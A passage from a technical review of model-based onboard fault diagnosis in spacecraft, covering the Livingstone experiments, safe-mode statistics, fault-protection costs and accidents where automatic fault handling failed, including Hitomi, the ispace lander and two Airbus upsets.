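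Bernard and colleagues conclude that Remote Agent achieved 100% of its validation objectives. These objectives covered functions, such as detecting a simulated failure or replanning after one. Two short runs were enough to demonstrate them, but provided little evidence of reliability. The developers filed 580 problem reports in the two years before the experiment, including 85 about Livingstone and 233 about the planner. Livingstone was the most stable of Remote Agent's three programs, but repairs on Deep Space One also needed the executive, so an error in the executive could make Livingstone useless.

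The experience also showed how much work late changes require. As the flight approached, a board of senior team members rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, because each one would have required new tests and the most realistic test equipment was scarce. In one four-week period, the team could run only 10 tests on one of the high-fidelity test systems. Editing a model was easy, as its designers had hoped, but even a small edit required laborious checks for unexpected effects elsewhere. The team sometimes preferred to avoid the situation that required a change rather than make the change.

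### The X-34 and X-37 spaceplanes

NASA next planned to use Livingstone 2 on reusable spaceplanes, where faster diagnosis might shorten maintenance between flights. NASA cancelled one of these, the X-34 rocket plane, before it could carry the experiment, so the engineers finished their work with simulated data on computers similar to those used in flight.

*The Livingstone Model of a Main Propulsion System* (Bajwa and Sweet, 2002) describes a model of the X-34's liquid oxygen and fuel tanks, the helium that pressurizes them, and the valves and sensors around them. The model applies only to the part of the flight before the rocket engine fires, when the X-34 is still attached to its carrier aircraft.

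Fixed failure probabilities led Livingstone 2 to put the wrong diagnosis first in one of their tests. The engineers simulated a fault in which both helium pressure regulators let the pressure rise too high. Livingstone 2 listed this as the second most likely diagnosis, after a single faulty pressure sensor. It expresses probabilities as ranks, each about ten times less likely than the one before. The faulty sensor had rank 2 and the pair of faulty regulators rank 4, so the software treated the wrong diagnosis as about 100 times more likely than the correct one.

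This is the correct answer given the model, since two independent failures are rarer than one. An operator who saw both candidates could check further. An automatic repair system that acted on the leading candidate would have ignored the sensor and let the pressure stay too high.

The second vehicle, the X-37, was an unpiloted spaceplane that Boeing was developing with NASA and the US Air Force. It was to spend up to 21 days in orbit and then land on a runway. Livingstone 2 was to monitor part of its electrical power system and the motors that move its control surfaces. The software would have run only in shadow mode, processing live data without commanding anything (Schwabacher, Samuels and Brownston, 2002, *The NASA Integrated Vehicle Health Management technology experiment for X-37*). Mission staff could have looked at its diagnoses, but the operating procedures did not depend on them.

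Even in shadow mode, Livingstone 2 could have destroyed the vehicle. It was to share a computer with the X-37's flight software, and the operating system had no memory protection, which normally stops one program from overwriting another's data. If an error made Livingstone 2 write to the wrong part of memory, the flight software could crash.

Boeing therefore set strict coding rules. The program could not use heap memory, which programs request as they run, because a request can fail if too little memory is left. It also could not use recursion, in which a function calls itself, because the memory needed is hard to bound in advance. Diagnosis programs often use both because the size of the search depends on the fault. By the end of the project, the engineers had removed all heap allocation from the program, cut its working memory by 85% and increased its speed by about 1,600%.

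The X-37 team also had to keep electrical noise from looking like a fault. Their filter counts how often a reading falls into each category, such as low or nominal, and reports a change only when the count for the new category reaches a set level. Schwabacher and colleagues note that too little filtering leads to false positives and too much can hide real failures. The waiting period of an ordinary limit check involves the same trade-off, and using a model does not avoid it because the model needs clean inputs.

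Timing was another source of error. Commands take a moment to affect the sensor readings, so the software waited for a fixed period after each command before attempting a diagnosis. If another command arrived during the wait, the wait started again. A rapid series of commands could therefore postpone diagnosis until the series was over, even if the fault occurred near the start.

The model had gaps where diagnosis might have been most useful. The team found no practical way to reduce a motor's continuously changing position to a few discrete values, so they relied on the X-37's own sensors to report whether the motors were working. They treated a device as infallible when no independent measurement could check its report about itself. The first version of the model also left out the vehicle's backup power sources, although the team had planned to expand it later.

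Schwabacher and colleagues tested the software's accuracy on 28 scenarios they wrote by hand, and believed every diagnosis was correct. But they had no simulation data for the equipment, and Boeing's engineers did not check the scenarios or the answers. The same people decided how the equipment would behave in both the model and the tests, so a misunderstanding about the hardware could have gone unnoticed. The team also simulated eleven 21-day missions with random inputs. The program did not crash or run out of memory, but these tests could not show whether its diagnoses were right.

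NASA suspended the experiment in February 2002 for lack of funding, before the team had tried its software with Boeing's. Schwabacher and colleagues state that this version of the software was not ready for flight because it had failed some acceptance tests and had not yet undergone others. Work on the vehicle continued, and a military version, the X-37B, reached orbit in 2010.

The X-37 experiment ended too early to show much about whether diagnosis would have helped the vehicle, but it provides some evidence about how the engineering work was organised. The people building the model had limited access to the engineers who knew the hardware, and the design kept changing. Schwabacher and colleagues also acknowledge that building a model still required Livingstone experts, who needed the vehicle engineers' time. This dependence was a technical limit of the tools as well as an organisational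 problem, since a modelling language that hardware engineers could use themselves would have reduced it.

### Livingstone 2 on EO-1

The EO-1 experiment put Livingstone 2 on a satellite that was already in orbit. Engineers at Ames were modeling a working spacecraft whose design was no longer changing, and they had several years of operating experience to draw on. They uploaded the software in September 2004, about a year after the project started.

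Livingstone 2 ran on the processor of the satellite's data recorder, alongside an automatic planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Its model covered two imaging instruments and the recorder. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that Livingstone 2 received only commands from this planner. So it could not follow what was happening when the satellite's main computer was in charge, and had to stay off during those periods. It sent its diagnoses to the ground and took no other action.

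The engineers made one important improvement to how the system handled time. The X-34 version had withheld certain readings from the diagnosis engine until a command had taken effect. This required a list of which commands affected which readings, written into the program rather than the model. On EO-1, any change to the program would have meant resending the entire software package to the satellite, which took over a week.

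For EO-1, the developers added temporary modes to the model instead. For example, an instrument cover passes through "opening" between "closed" and "open", and during that time the model makes no prediction about the cover's sensors. Livingstone 2 can still diagnose other components. When a timer runs out, the cover's mode changes to "open" and its sensor readings have to match. This change separated the general engine from the specific model again, as the designers had intended, but it made the model larger and someone had to choose the length of every delay.

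#### The planned tests

The team defined 17 scenarios based on the normal sequence for taking an image. Two contained no fault, and each of the others simulated one of the model's 15 fault modes by changing the relevant telemetry. A test succeeded if the simulated fault was among the candidates and the other candidates were possible given the evidence. On this measure, Hayden and colleagues validated 16 of the 17 scenarios in flight.

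Livingstone 2 could refine a diagnosis as new data arrived. In one scenario, the engineers simulated a failure of the sensor that indicates when an instrument's cover is fully open. After the command to open the cover, the software listed two candidates, a failed sensor and a cover stuck partway. Later, a second sensor showed that the cover had closed fully on command. A stuck cover could not have closed, so the failed sensor was the only remaining candidate.

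Most of the other diagnoses stayed ambiguous. In ground tests on hardware like the satellite's, Hayden and colleagues list a single final candidate for only 4 of the 14 faults that Livingstone 2 detected. For one of the instruments, a cover stuck open and a failed cover sensor produced the same two candidates. The tests measured whether the software reasoned correctly from its model, which is a lower standard than identifying the fault, so both of these tests counted as successes. But the software could not have told an operator whether the instrument was still usable.

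The scenario that failed involved the data gate, a switch that starts and stops the flow of image data. The engineers simulated a data gate that would not turn on. The planner commanded it on and then off before any reading of the "on" state had arrived. By the time the telemetry came in, the gate was off, as it should have been, so the software reported no fault. The model and the search worked correctly, but there was no reading while the fault was visible.

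#### Long runs in orbit

After the planned tests, the team left Livingstone 2 running for long periods, hoping it would find a real fault. It ran for at least 143 days in total, during which the satellite took images about 15 times a day. The longest run lasted 55 days. None of the modeled components failed during these runs.

Livingstone 2 reported faults twice, and both reports were false positives. During the first long run, the satellite began taking an image before it had finished sending earlier data to the ground. This version of the software received the recorder's readings, which the transmission had changed, but not the commands for the transmission. Since none of the commands it had received could explain the readings, it diagnosed a failure.

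The second false positive occurred because two messages arrived in the wrong order. The processor was fully occupied, which delayed the notice that an instrument's cover motor had been commanded on. A reading that showed the motor's power on appeared in the log about 0.3 seconds before the command that caused it. As Hayden and colleagues point out, Livingstone 2 behaved correctly given the information it received, but an operator would still have had a false alarm, and an automatic repair system might have acted on it.

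Hayden and colleagues conclude that the 55-day run produced no false positives, although their table of test runs lists the second false positive at the end of that run. Two false positives in 143 days is a low rate. A satellite that entered safe mode at each one would have done so about once every ten weeks. The model was also small and relatively simple. When the planner took on new activities between the runs, the team changed the model only minimally, partly to preserve its good record.

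The absence of real faults limits the conclusions more than the false positives do. The software ran in orbit for weeks without crashing and seldom raised false alarms. But because no real faults occurred, the runs can't show how often it would detect one or whether a diagnosis would have saved a mission. Longer tests would add evidence slowly. If a satellite had one fault a year that the model covered, collecting ten cases would take about ten years.

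Hayden and colleagues regarded the experiment as proof that Livingstone 2 had reached technology readiness level 7, the stage on NASA's scale at which a prototype works in space. That claim is fair, but the scale measures how mature a technology is, and software can reach a high level without being worth using on a mission.

#### Strengths and weaknesses

Hayden and colleagues say Livingstone 2 can do things they found the satellite's scripted rules could not, such as tracing several alarms to one cause and recognising failed sensors. Using a single model also keeps its conclusions consistent. The researchers expect models to scale better than rules, but acknowledge that they have not proven this by modelling a very large system and comparing the two approaches.

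They are equally open about the weaknesses, most of which concern things that Livingstone 2 could not represent.

| Weakness | Example | Consequence on EO-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Works only with discrete values | The level in a tank that is slowly overfilling | The model left out attitude control, power and an instrument cooler |
| Cannot represent changes that happen without a command | A relief valve that opens under pressure | None, since the modelled components had no such changes |
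| Cannot predict commands that a device gives itself | An instrument that runs its own lamp calibration | Other software had to supply the hidden commands |
| Has no built-in sense of time | The delay between a command and its effect | Engineers added temporary modes and timers |
| Cannot predict gradual failures or follow chains of failures | A failed regulator whose pressure surge breaks a valve | None, since engineers identified no such faults in the modelled equipment |
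| Does not estimate how serious a fault is | A fault that needs action within minutes | Diagnoses gave operators no indication of urgency |
| Must start from a known state | A program started while an instrument is in use | Operators could start it only when the satellite was idle |

Speed was a further problem. The recorder's processor could execute about 8 million instructions per second and was also running the recorder and the planner. Sensors produced readings every 1 to 4 seconds, but the software that passed them on often fell behind, so Livingstone 2 had to wait 8 to 40 seconds for the information it needed. That is fast enough for a camera cover but would be too slow for a fault that can damage a spacecraft within a second. Hayden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated Livingstone 2 diagnosing faults within milliseconds.

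The recovery function was left out for lack of spare hardware and because it would have required a second copy of Livingstone 2 and made the experiment much more complicated. Without the recovery function, the software kept reporting each fault it had diagnosed until someone shut the program down, even if a backup had restored the lost function.

Better tools could remove some of these weaknesses, and Ames was already developing a successor that combined discrete and continuous models. Faster processors would shorten the delays. But neither would give a diagnosis program access to commands that the spacecraft's designers hadn't made available to it, and this lack of access was the underlying problem in the first false positive. Hayden and colleagues note that engineers usually add diagnosis to a spacecraft after designing it, and recommend designing it in from the start. That makes the technology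 hard to introduce, because a project would have to commit to it before seeing evidence that it was worth having.

### From experiments to adoption

In 2000, the Remote Agent developers expected their work to spread. Bernard and colleagues list prototypes at several NASA centres, for uses including planetary rovers, life support and making rocket fuel on Mars. They also name Deep Space Three, a planned mission with two or three cooperating spacecraft, as a possible early use. James Kurien co-wrote that report. Ten years later, he and Moreno wrote that their expectations "have not been matched by effective benefits in the field".

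The price of the diagnosis engine does not explain the difference, because Ames had released Livingstone 2 as open-source software by the time of the EO-1 flight. Any project could have used the engine without paying to develop it, but would still have had to build and test a model, connect it to the spacecraft's commands and telemetry, and find room for it on a slow processor. Most of the difficulties in the experiments arose during this work, which weakens the case that a reusable engine would save money.

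Small satellites have since offered a cheaper way to test diagnosis software in orbit. In 2019 the University of Würzburg launched SONATE, a shoebox-sized satellite that carried a model-based diagnosis system as an experiment. Engineers also worked on using MONSID, another model-based diagnosis program, with JPL's small space telescope ASTERIA. It is uncertain whether MONSID ran in orbit before JPL lost contact with ASTERIA in December 2019.

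Both projects were demonstrations, so they do not contradict Kurien and Moreno's statement that no spacecraft project they knew of had adopted the technology for operations. Later accounts by Schulte (2018) and by Gizzi and colleagues (2022) are also consistent with it, but they describe common practice and do not survey every mission. The statement may well still hold in 2026, but the evidence is not strong enough to be certain. For example, a mission that used model-based diagnosis for a single subsystem could easily have been missed.

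## Spacecraft operating records and budgets

Livingstone 2 encountered no real faults during its long runs on EO-1, so the experiment couldn't show how often a spacecraft needs a diagnosis. Safe-mode records from working missions give a better idea.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Travis Imken and colleagues compiled the main set of records at JPL for a 2018 paper. The set covers 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with the Jupiter probe Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey use these records in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* to estimate how much time a future mission would lose to such events.

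Many records are incomplete. In *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari (2018) counts about 180 usable intervals between safing events and 120 usable recovery times. Pujari adds that the recovery times are usually overestimates because few missions documented them to the minute.

Both analyses fit the intervals with a Weibull distribution, a curve that reliability engineers often use. The probability that a spacecraft goes at least a time t without another safe mode is

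R(t) = exp[−(t/θ)^β]

where θ sets the typical length of an interval and β determines whether the risk rises or falls as the interval goes on. The best fit has a θ of 228 days and a β of 0.87. The average interval is then 245 days, or about eight months, although half of the intervals are shorter than 150 days.

A β below 1 means another safe mode becomes less likely the longer a spacecraft goes without one. This may be because faults come in clusters, but pooling the missions could produce the same pattern. If some spacecraft are much more reliable than others, most of the long intervals come from the reliable ones. The pooled risk then appears to fall over time even if the risk on each spacecraft is constant.

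The average recovery takes 56 hours, and about 72% end within three days. A mixture of two Weibull curves fits the recovery times better than a single curve. In this mixture, about 95% of recoveries belong to a group that averages two days, and the other 5% cluster around nine days. The slow group accounts for about a fifth of all recovery time.

Pujari also sorted the missions into three classes, named after NASA's Discovery, New Frontiers and Flagship programmes for small, medium and large missions. The records are too limited to show whether class makes a difference. Only three of the missions are large, and the records for one of those, the Mars Science Laboratory, cover only its flight to Mars. The other two, Galileo and Cassini, both spent years at the outer planets, so a difference between large and small missions could be due to distance or age. Pujari and colleagues also trained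 a statistical model to predict intervals from class, destination and other factors. Its typical error was about 260 days, longer than the average interval.

Individual spacecraft differ widely. One Mars mission in the records averaged 186 days between events and 76 hours per recovery. Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010 for the second time in more than six years at Saturn, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. At the average rate, it would have been about the ninth time. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular mission would gain from better diagnosis.

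### How much time safe modes cost

Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars orbiter mission a million times. Each outage consisted of a wait for the next contact with Earth, the recovery, and 12 hours to resume normal work. The orbiter had a contact every three days, so the wait averaged a day and a half.

The results are high percentiles, because designers need to know how bad an unlucky mission could be. An average mission would lose less time to outages. The fitted averages are one outage every 245 days, lasting about 4.3 days, which takes up 1.8% of the mission.

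Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019) give a higher figure in *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*, stating that safe modes block 4% of nominal spaceflight operations. They call this a lower bound because other anomalies can interrupt work without triggering safe mode. Their paper, written for the survey that sets priorities for US astronomy, argues for autonomous spacecraft. One author works for Okean Solutions, which developed the MONSID diagnosis program.

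| Basis of the estimate | Share of mission time lost |
|---|---|
| Average recovery time only | about 1% |
| Average outage, including the wait for contact and the restart | about 1.8% |
| Simulated Mars orbiter, 95th percentile | 2.8–2.9% |
| Simulated Mars orbiter, 99.7th percentile | 3.7–3.9% |
| Amini and colleagues | 4% |

The 4% estimate is close to the share of time the simulated orbiter lost in its worst runs and more than twice its average loss. It might still be right for a different mix of missions, but Amini and colleagues take it from earlier work and do not show the calculation. Pujari and colleagues note that nearly every spacecraft in the JPL records has at least one event with an incomplete recovery timeline, so it may be impossible to check the estimate against the exact share of time lost on past missions.

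### How many safe modes could software avert?

Amini and colleagues estimate that onboard planning combined with onboard diagnosis might prevent about half of all safe modes. That would give each space observatory about one more week of operation a year, or 11 weeks across NASA's fleet. If safe modes take up 1.8% of a mission rather than 4%, the gain per observatory falls to about three days.

They give two reasons for expecting such a large reduction. Instead of stopping everything, a planner could safely restore the minimum functions needed for science. Diagnostic software could also monitor the equipment that determines and controls attitude, which they describe as a major source of safe modes. They show the distribution of events by outage length, but give no rule for deciding which events software could have averted. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of diagnosis from that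 of planning.

A stronger estimate would require checking, for each event, whether a model would have included the fault, whether the sensors could have distinguished it from other faults, and whether the spacecraft had a spare or a workaround. The JPL records divide causes into hardware, software, operations, environment and unknown. A model of the hardware would be little help against most software errors and mistaken commands. An onboard program would also be unlikely to identify causes that investigators on the ground never found.

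Software that averted half of the events might save less than half of the lost time. The faults that people resolve fastest are probably the ones they understand best, and therefore the easiest to model. On the single fitted curve, the faster half of recoveries takes up only 18% of total recovery time. Averting just those events would save about a third of the lost time, because it would also eliminate their waits for contact and restarts.

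Software simpler than a diagnosis engine can also prevent some safe modes. Amini and colleagues report that command sequences with built-in conditions reduced the number of safe modes caused by memory overflow on the Spitzer Space Telescope.

An average also doesn't show how much the timing of an outage matters. After Cassini entered safe mode in 2010, JPL did not expect it to be fully operational in time for a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan nine days later, but the mission had 53 more Titan flybys planned. A spacecraft that passes its target only once has no later chance to observe it.

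Spacecraft with ion engines are also vulnerable because they may have to thrust for months. Pujari and colleagues warn that each day of missed thrust can delay arrival by more than a day. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses an example route that includes 276 days of continuous thrust. Based on the fitted intervals, the chance of at least one safe mode in that time is about 70%.

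Designers can prepare for an engine outage by choosing a route that still reaches the destination afterward. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) applies a similar idea to holding an orbit. It models the spacecraft as switching randomly between full control and none. Neither approach requires the spacecraft to diagnose why the engine stopped.

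### Why fault protection went over budget

Even if spacecraft lose little time to safe modes, a diagnosis engine could be worthwhile if it made fault protection cheaper to build. NASA found that fault protection costs had grown significantly on four of five planetary missions, which suggests room for savings. However, *Results from the NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop*, by Newhouse, McDougal and colleagues, explains that NASA chose the five partly because they had exceeded their budgets, so the same proportion can't be assumed for planetary missions in general. The paper gives no dollar figures, so the possible saving is unknown.

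They trace the growth to decisions made in the earliest project phases, although the consequences appeared only in late development or in flight. A planetary mission that misses its launch window may have to wait a long time for another, so managers usually add staff rather than postpone the launch. On one mission, the fault management team grew far beyond its planned size as launch approached. Hurried fixes then made the software more complex and required more tests, a cycle that one team called the "death spiral".

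Participants in the April 2008 workshop agreed that they had underestimated fault management from the start of their projects. They considered the available designs capable enough, so they concluded that technology was not the limiting factor. But they were less satisfied with the tools for understanding those designs. In one case study, even an experienced engineer struggled to work out how all the monitors and responses interacted.

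A reusable diagnosis engine would have affected the causes of cost growth in different ways.

A diagnosis engine would probably have made late staffing more harmful, because somebody has to write the model before testing can begin. Projects often made fault management part of a systems engineer's job, divided the work among the hardware and software teams, and left the test team to integrate the parts. On the X-37, writing the model required time from the engineers who knew the hardware, and a project short of fault management staff would have struggled to provide that time.

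A model might have made unclear ownership easier to fix, because it puts the assumptions about faults in one place. Writing the model can also expose misunderstandings. One contractor took "single fault tolerant" to mean that the system should survive one error, by either the spacecraft or an operator, while the project team wanted it to survive one of each. Someone would have had to settle that before modelling the system. But the model's owner would still have needed authority over the other teams, which only management can provide.

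Projects also took on more work when they changed how much risk they would accept. Missions often won approval by accepting fairly high risk to control costs, then became more cautious as launch approached. With a model-based engine, engineers could add a fault mode to the model instead of writing another rule and checking it against all the others. But most of the cost growth came during testing, where easier editing would not have saved much. Remote Agent's developers found that even a small change to a model required laborious checks.

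The strongest argument for a generic engine is that a new project can build a model from reusable parts instead of adapting old rules. This avoids some of the problems that missions have had with inherited designs. One mission inherited a design with limited redundancy, and adding what the new spacecraft needed made the software much harder to understand and test. Another inherited complexity that it did not need. The workshop concluded that fault management systems are largely not inheritable.

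Much of the fault protection work that spacecraft have in common is already well understood. According to NASA guidance, JPL spacecraft share many fault protection requirements, including protecting the main computers, communication, temperature and power. Most also have a general-purpose safe mode. The remaining requirements are specific to each mission, and engineers would still have to model those from scratch.

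The last cause was that managers had no good metrics for estimating the complexity of a fault management system or measuring its progress. A model provides counts, such as how many faults it includes and how many of those the sensors can distinguish. These counts would show gaps in coverage but would not predict the cost of testing. Newhouse and colleagues note that the number of tests grows faster than the complexity of the system.

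Amini and colleagues, by contrast, call the main gap cultural, because few people in the space community have the experience to review an autonomous mission, and engineers prefer designs that have flown before. They recommend that NASA give cost-capped missions a credit for using the technology. A credit could make sense even if the technology eventually pays for itself, because the first project to use it would bear most of the cost of proving it, while later projects would share the benefit.

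### Diagnosis on the ground

Most of the possible benefits for project managers come from a good model, which can be just as useful on the ground. Ground computers are faster than a spacecraft's, engineers can correct an error without sending new software into space, and a wrong diagnosis does not trigger a command. In the 1990s, the satellite manufacturer Matra Marconi Space developed DIAMS, a program to help ground engineers trace satellite faults. NASA's Ames Research Center later built an experimental tool to help flight controllers find the causes of alarms in the International Space Station's computer network.

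Diagnosis software can also be useful before launch. In one of the workshop's case studies, test data contained signs of a problem that later appeared in flight, but the team had no time to analyse them. Software that checked every test against a model might have flagged the problem. Amini and colleagues report that in JPL's tests on an experimental rover, such software found hardware problems that engineers had missed.

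Waiting for people does little harm when the spacecraft is stable and the lost work can be repeated. The distance to Earth makes little difference in these cases, because a signal takes at most about three hours to reach Saturn and return, while the average recovery takes 56 hours. More frequent contact would save more time. If the simulated Mars orbiter had a contact every day instead of every three days, the average wait would fall from 36 hours to 12. This would shorten the average outage by almost a quarter, but it would require more staff and more time on NASA's large antennas.

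People also make mistakes when they hurry. Newhouse and colleagues describe a team that skipped its normal recovery procedure to save observing time. The spacecraft recovered only to an intermediate safe mode, and the mission lost more time than the normal procedure would have taken. Better diagnosis on the ground might have helped, but an onboard program designed to resume work quickly could make the same kind of mistake.

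Autonomy is most valuable during orbit insertion and landing, when the spacecraft may have only seconds to act and a reply from the ground would arrive too late. But delays like those of Livingstone 2 on EO-1 could make a diagnosis useless in these situations. Unless the diagnosis engine is much faster, a prepared response, such as an immediate switch to a backup unit, is a better fit.

Onboard diagnosis looks more useful when people on the ground have too little time to diagnose a fault but software has enough time to search for it. According to Newhouse and colleagues, a spacecraft flying past its target has between hours and weeks to collect its data. A two-day recovery could take up most of a short encounter, while software that found the fault and switched to a spare in ten minutes would save nearly all of it. A quick repair is also valuable during a long period of thrust with little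 margin for delay. Few missions spend much time in such situations, but for those that do, the average loss across all spacecraft understates the value of a quick repair.

People may also have less opportunity to diagnose faults on future missions. Researchers at JPL argue that the current approach to fault protection is "not sustainable" as missions require more autonomy. They propose a low-cost test environment that combines MONSID with a spacecraft simulator, which is a step towards adoption but not yet adoption.

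Large constellations pose a different problem because faults increase with the number of satellites. If 1,000 satellites each entered safe mode as often as the interplanetary spacecraft in JPL's records, operators would face about four safe-mode entries a day. Earth satellites may enter safe mode at a very different rate, but no team could give every case the attention that a single planetary probe receives. Amini and colleagues say that the satellite company Planet has already outgrown traditional commanding and schedules its fleet automatically.

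This is a good reason to automate diagnosis, but a weaker reason to run it on board. Satellites in low Earth orbit can contact the ground often, and one program on the ground can serve the whole fleet. When the satellites share a design, a fault that engineers have diagnosed on one may appear on many others, so a simple rule may be enough to identify it the next time. The operator can also compare a faulty satellite with hundreds of healthy ones, which a program on a single satellite can't do without receiving their data.

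## Accidents in which onboard fault handling failed

The average spacecraft spends little of its time in safe mode, but an automatic response can also destroy the whole mission. Investigators have examined several failures of onboard fault handling in detail, including three spacecraft losses, two airliner upsets and a robotaxi collision. None of the vehicles carried a Livingstone-type diagnosis engine. Their software relied on limit checks, voting, filters and prepared responses, so the cases provide only indirect evidence about model-based diagnosis.

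Onboard fault handling can fail in four ways. The software can miss a fault, report a fault in a working component, recognise a real fault but choose the wrong repair, or choose a sensible repair that is itself defective, for instance because someone entered a wrong number in it. Better diagnosis could prevent missed faults and false alarms, but it would not correct a defective repair.

### Hitomi

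Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March, before regular observations had started. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations.

Hitomi normally determined its attitude using a gyroscope unit, which measured how fast the satellite was turning, and a star tracker, which measured which way it pointed. Gyroscope readings contain a small steady error called a bias, so the software used the star tracker to estimate the bias and subtract it. The software restarted this calculation after each turn to a new target, and for a short time its bias estimate was much too high. The designers accepted this error because restarting gave an accurate attitude sooner and left more time for observing. Further star tracker readings normally corrected the estimate.

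At about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March, after Hitomi turned towards a distant galaxy, the star tracker locked on but lost its lock within minutes, probably because it had too few bright stars in view. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7° an hour. Hitomi was not rotating, but the software calculated that it was and used the reaction wheels (motor-driven flywheels) to stop the rotation. This made the satellite turn at about 22° an hour.

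The star tracker soon recovered and gave the true attitude. By then its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than 1°, and the designers had programmed the software to reject readings that far off, to guard against occasional noise.

A sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the check for entering safe mode did not use it. The sensor gave proportional readings only within 20° of the Sun, while Hitomi could point up to 30° away during normal work, so the designers feared that using the sensor would trigger safe mode unnecessarily. They based the check on the software's own attitude estimate, so an error in the estimate also disabled the check. Turning at 22° an hour, Hitomi must have left its permitted range within three hours, more than three hours before it broke up.

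Meanwhile the wheels kept gaining speed. The magnetic devices that normally slow them down also depended on the attitude estimate and did not work properly. When the wheels reached their limit, the software correctly detected that they could no longer control the satellite. It switched to the thrusters to stop the rotation and turn the solar panels towards the Sun, but the thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels and an extendable boom broke off at about 10:37.

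The thruster settings were wrong. Controllers had uploaded them four weeks earlier, after the boom extended and changed the satellite's balance. An operator at a support company did not know to convert several negative numbers into positive ones before entering them in a software tool. The operator was doing the task for the first time, and the tool had no manual. Another operator received a spoken request to run a simulation, but the request did not make clear that the new settings needed checking. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had verified the settings.

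A better model could have helped Hitomi's software recognize that the supposed rotation wasn't real. If the software's attitude estimate was right, the star tracker and the sun sensor were both wrong, and the falling output of the solar panels needed a separate explanation. A wrong bias estimate explains all three observations. But JAXA's example of a proper design is simpler. It connects a sun sensor with a wider view to the safe-mode check, which would have reset the bias and left the wheels in control. The thrusters would not have fired that day, although their settings would still have been wrong the next time Hitomi needed them.

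JAXA's findings also support the view that engineering organisation matters more than tools. The project had detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety. Designers discussed an automatic response for when star tracker data stopped updating. They decided ground staff could handle the problem, but did not adequately explain the procedure to them.

### Correct readings rejected

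The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 after the software rejected a working sensor. The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The software filtered out readings too far from the estimate, so it treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

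The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second when the software estimated its altitude as zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell, and according to SpaceNews it hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was meant "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." The risk of sensor trouble was real, since ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and the company reported that its rangefinder had delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. A filter strict enough to exclude a broken rangefinder may also exclude a working one over rough ground, while a looser filter may accept false readings from a broken one.

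A terrain map would have predicted the jump in altitude. ispace had moved the landing site from a plain to a crater after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. A diagnosis engine that modelled only the lander's components would also have lacked this terrain information. It would have had two candidate explanations, a failed rangefinder and a wrong altitude estimate, and might well have ranked the rangefinder first. But an engine that kept both candidates could have used later evidence, because the lander kept descending after its estimate put it on the ground.

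Voting can also reject the correct reading. On 5 November 2014, two frozen sensors outvoted a third on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes the sensors as three small vanes that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit.

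Two of the vanes froze in position during the climb, at about 4.5°. This was harmless at first, but the limit for stall protection falls as the aircraft speeds up. Near 31,000 feet it had dropped to 4.2°, so the computers calculated that the aircraft was too close to a stall. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and switched off the autopilot, and the stall protection immediately pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. During the descent, the computers rejected the third vane because its reading differed from those of the two frozen ones. The captain levelled off at 27,000 feet, but had to keep the control stick pulled more than halfway back to stay there.

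The crew found no procedure for the situation and sent text messages to the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit connected to the third vane if necessary, but doing so made no difference. They then studied the vane readings, which the aircraft had sent automatically, and realised that the first two vanes might have frozen. Almost an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off one of the units connected to those vanes. The flight controls changed to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

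A Livingstone-type engine could have made the same mistake as the flight computers, just as Livingstone 2 wrongly attributed the fault to one pressure sensor rather than two regulators in the X-34 tests. To avoid it, the engine's model would have to include ice as a common cause, since ice can affect two vanes at once. The engine would also need to take into account that both readings had stayed constant for several minutes while the aircraft climbed.

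Frozen vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident in November 2008, when an Airbus A320 stalled during low-speed checks off Perpignan, France, and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors. After the Lufthansa incident, European regulators required crews to learn a procedure that disables the stall protection by switching off two of the three units. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain sensors, but neither measure improved the aircraft's onboard diagnosis.

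### False readings accepted

On Qantas flight 72, the checks let false data through. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending occasional wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight computers abruptly pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, states that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many had not fastened their seat belts and hit the ceiling.

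The flight computers normally used the average angle of attack from units 1 and 2, after checking that all three units agreed. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. A single short spike had no effect, but a second spike present just as the 1.2 seconds ended went into the average. On flight 72, a false reading of 50.6° and a true one of 2.3° produced an average of about 26°, so the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall. For almost two seconds, they did not respond when the captain pulled back on his stick.

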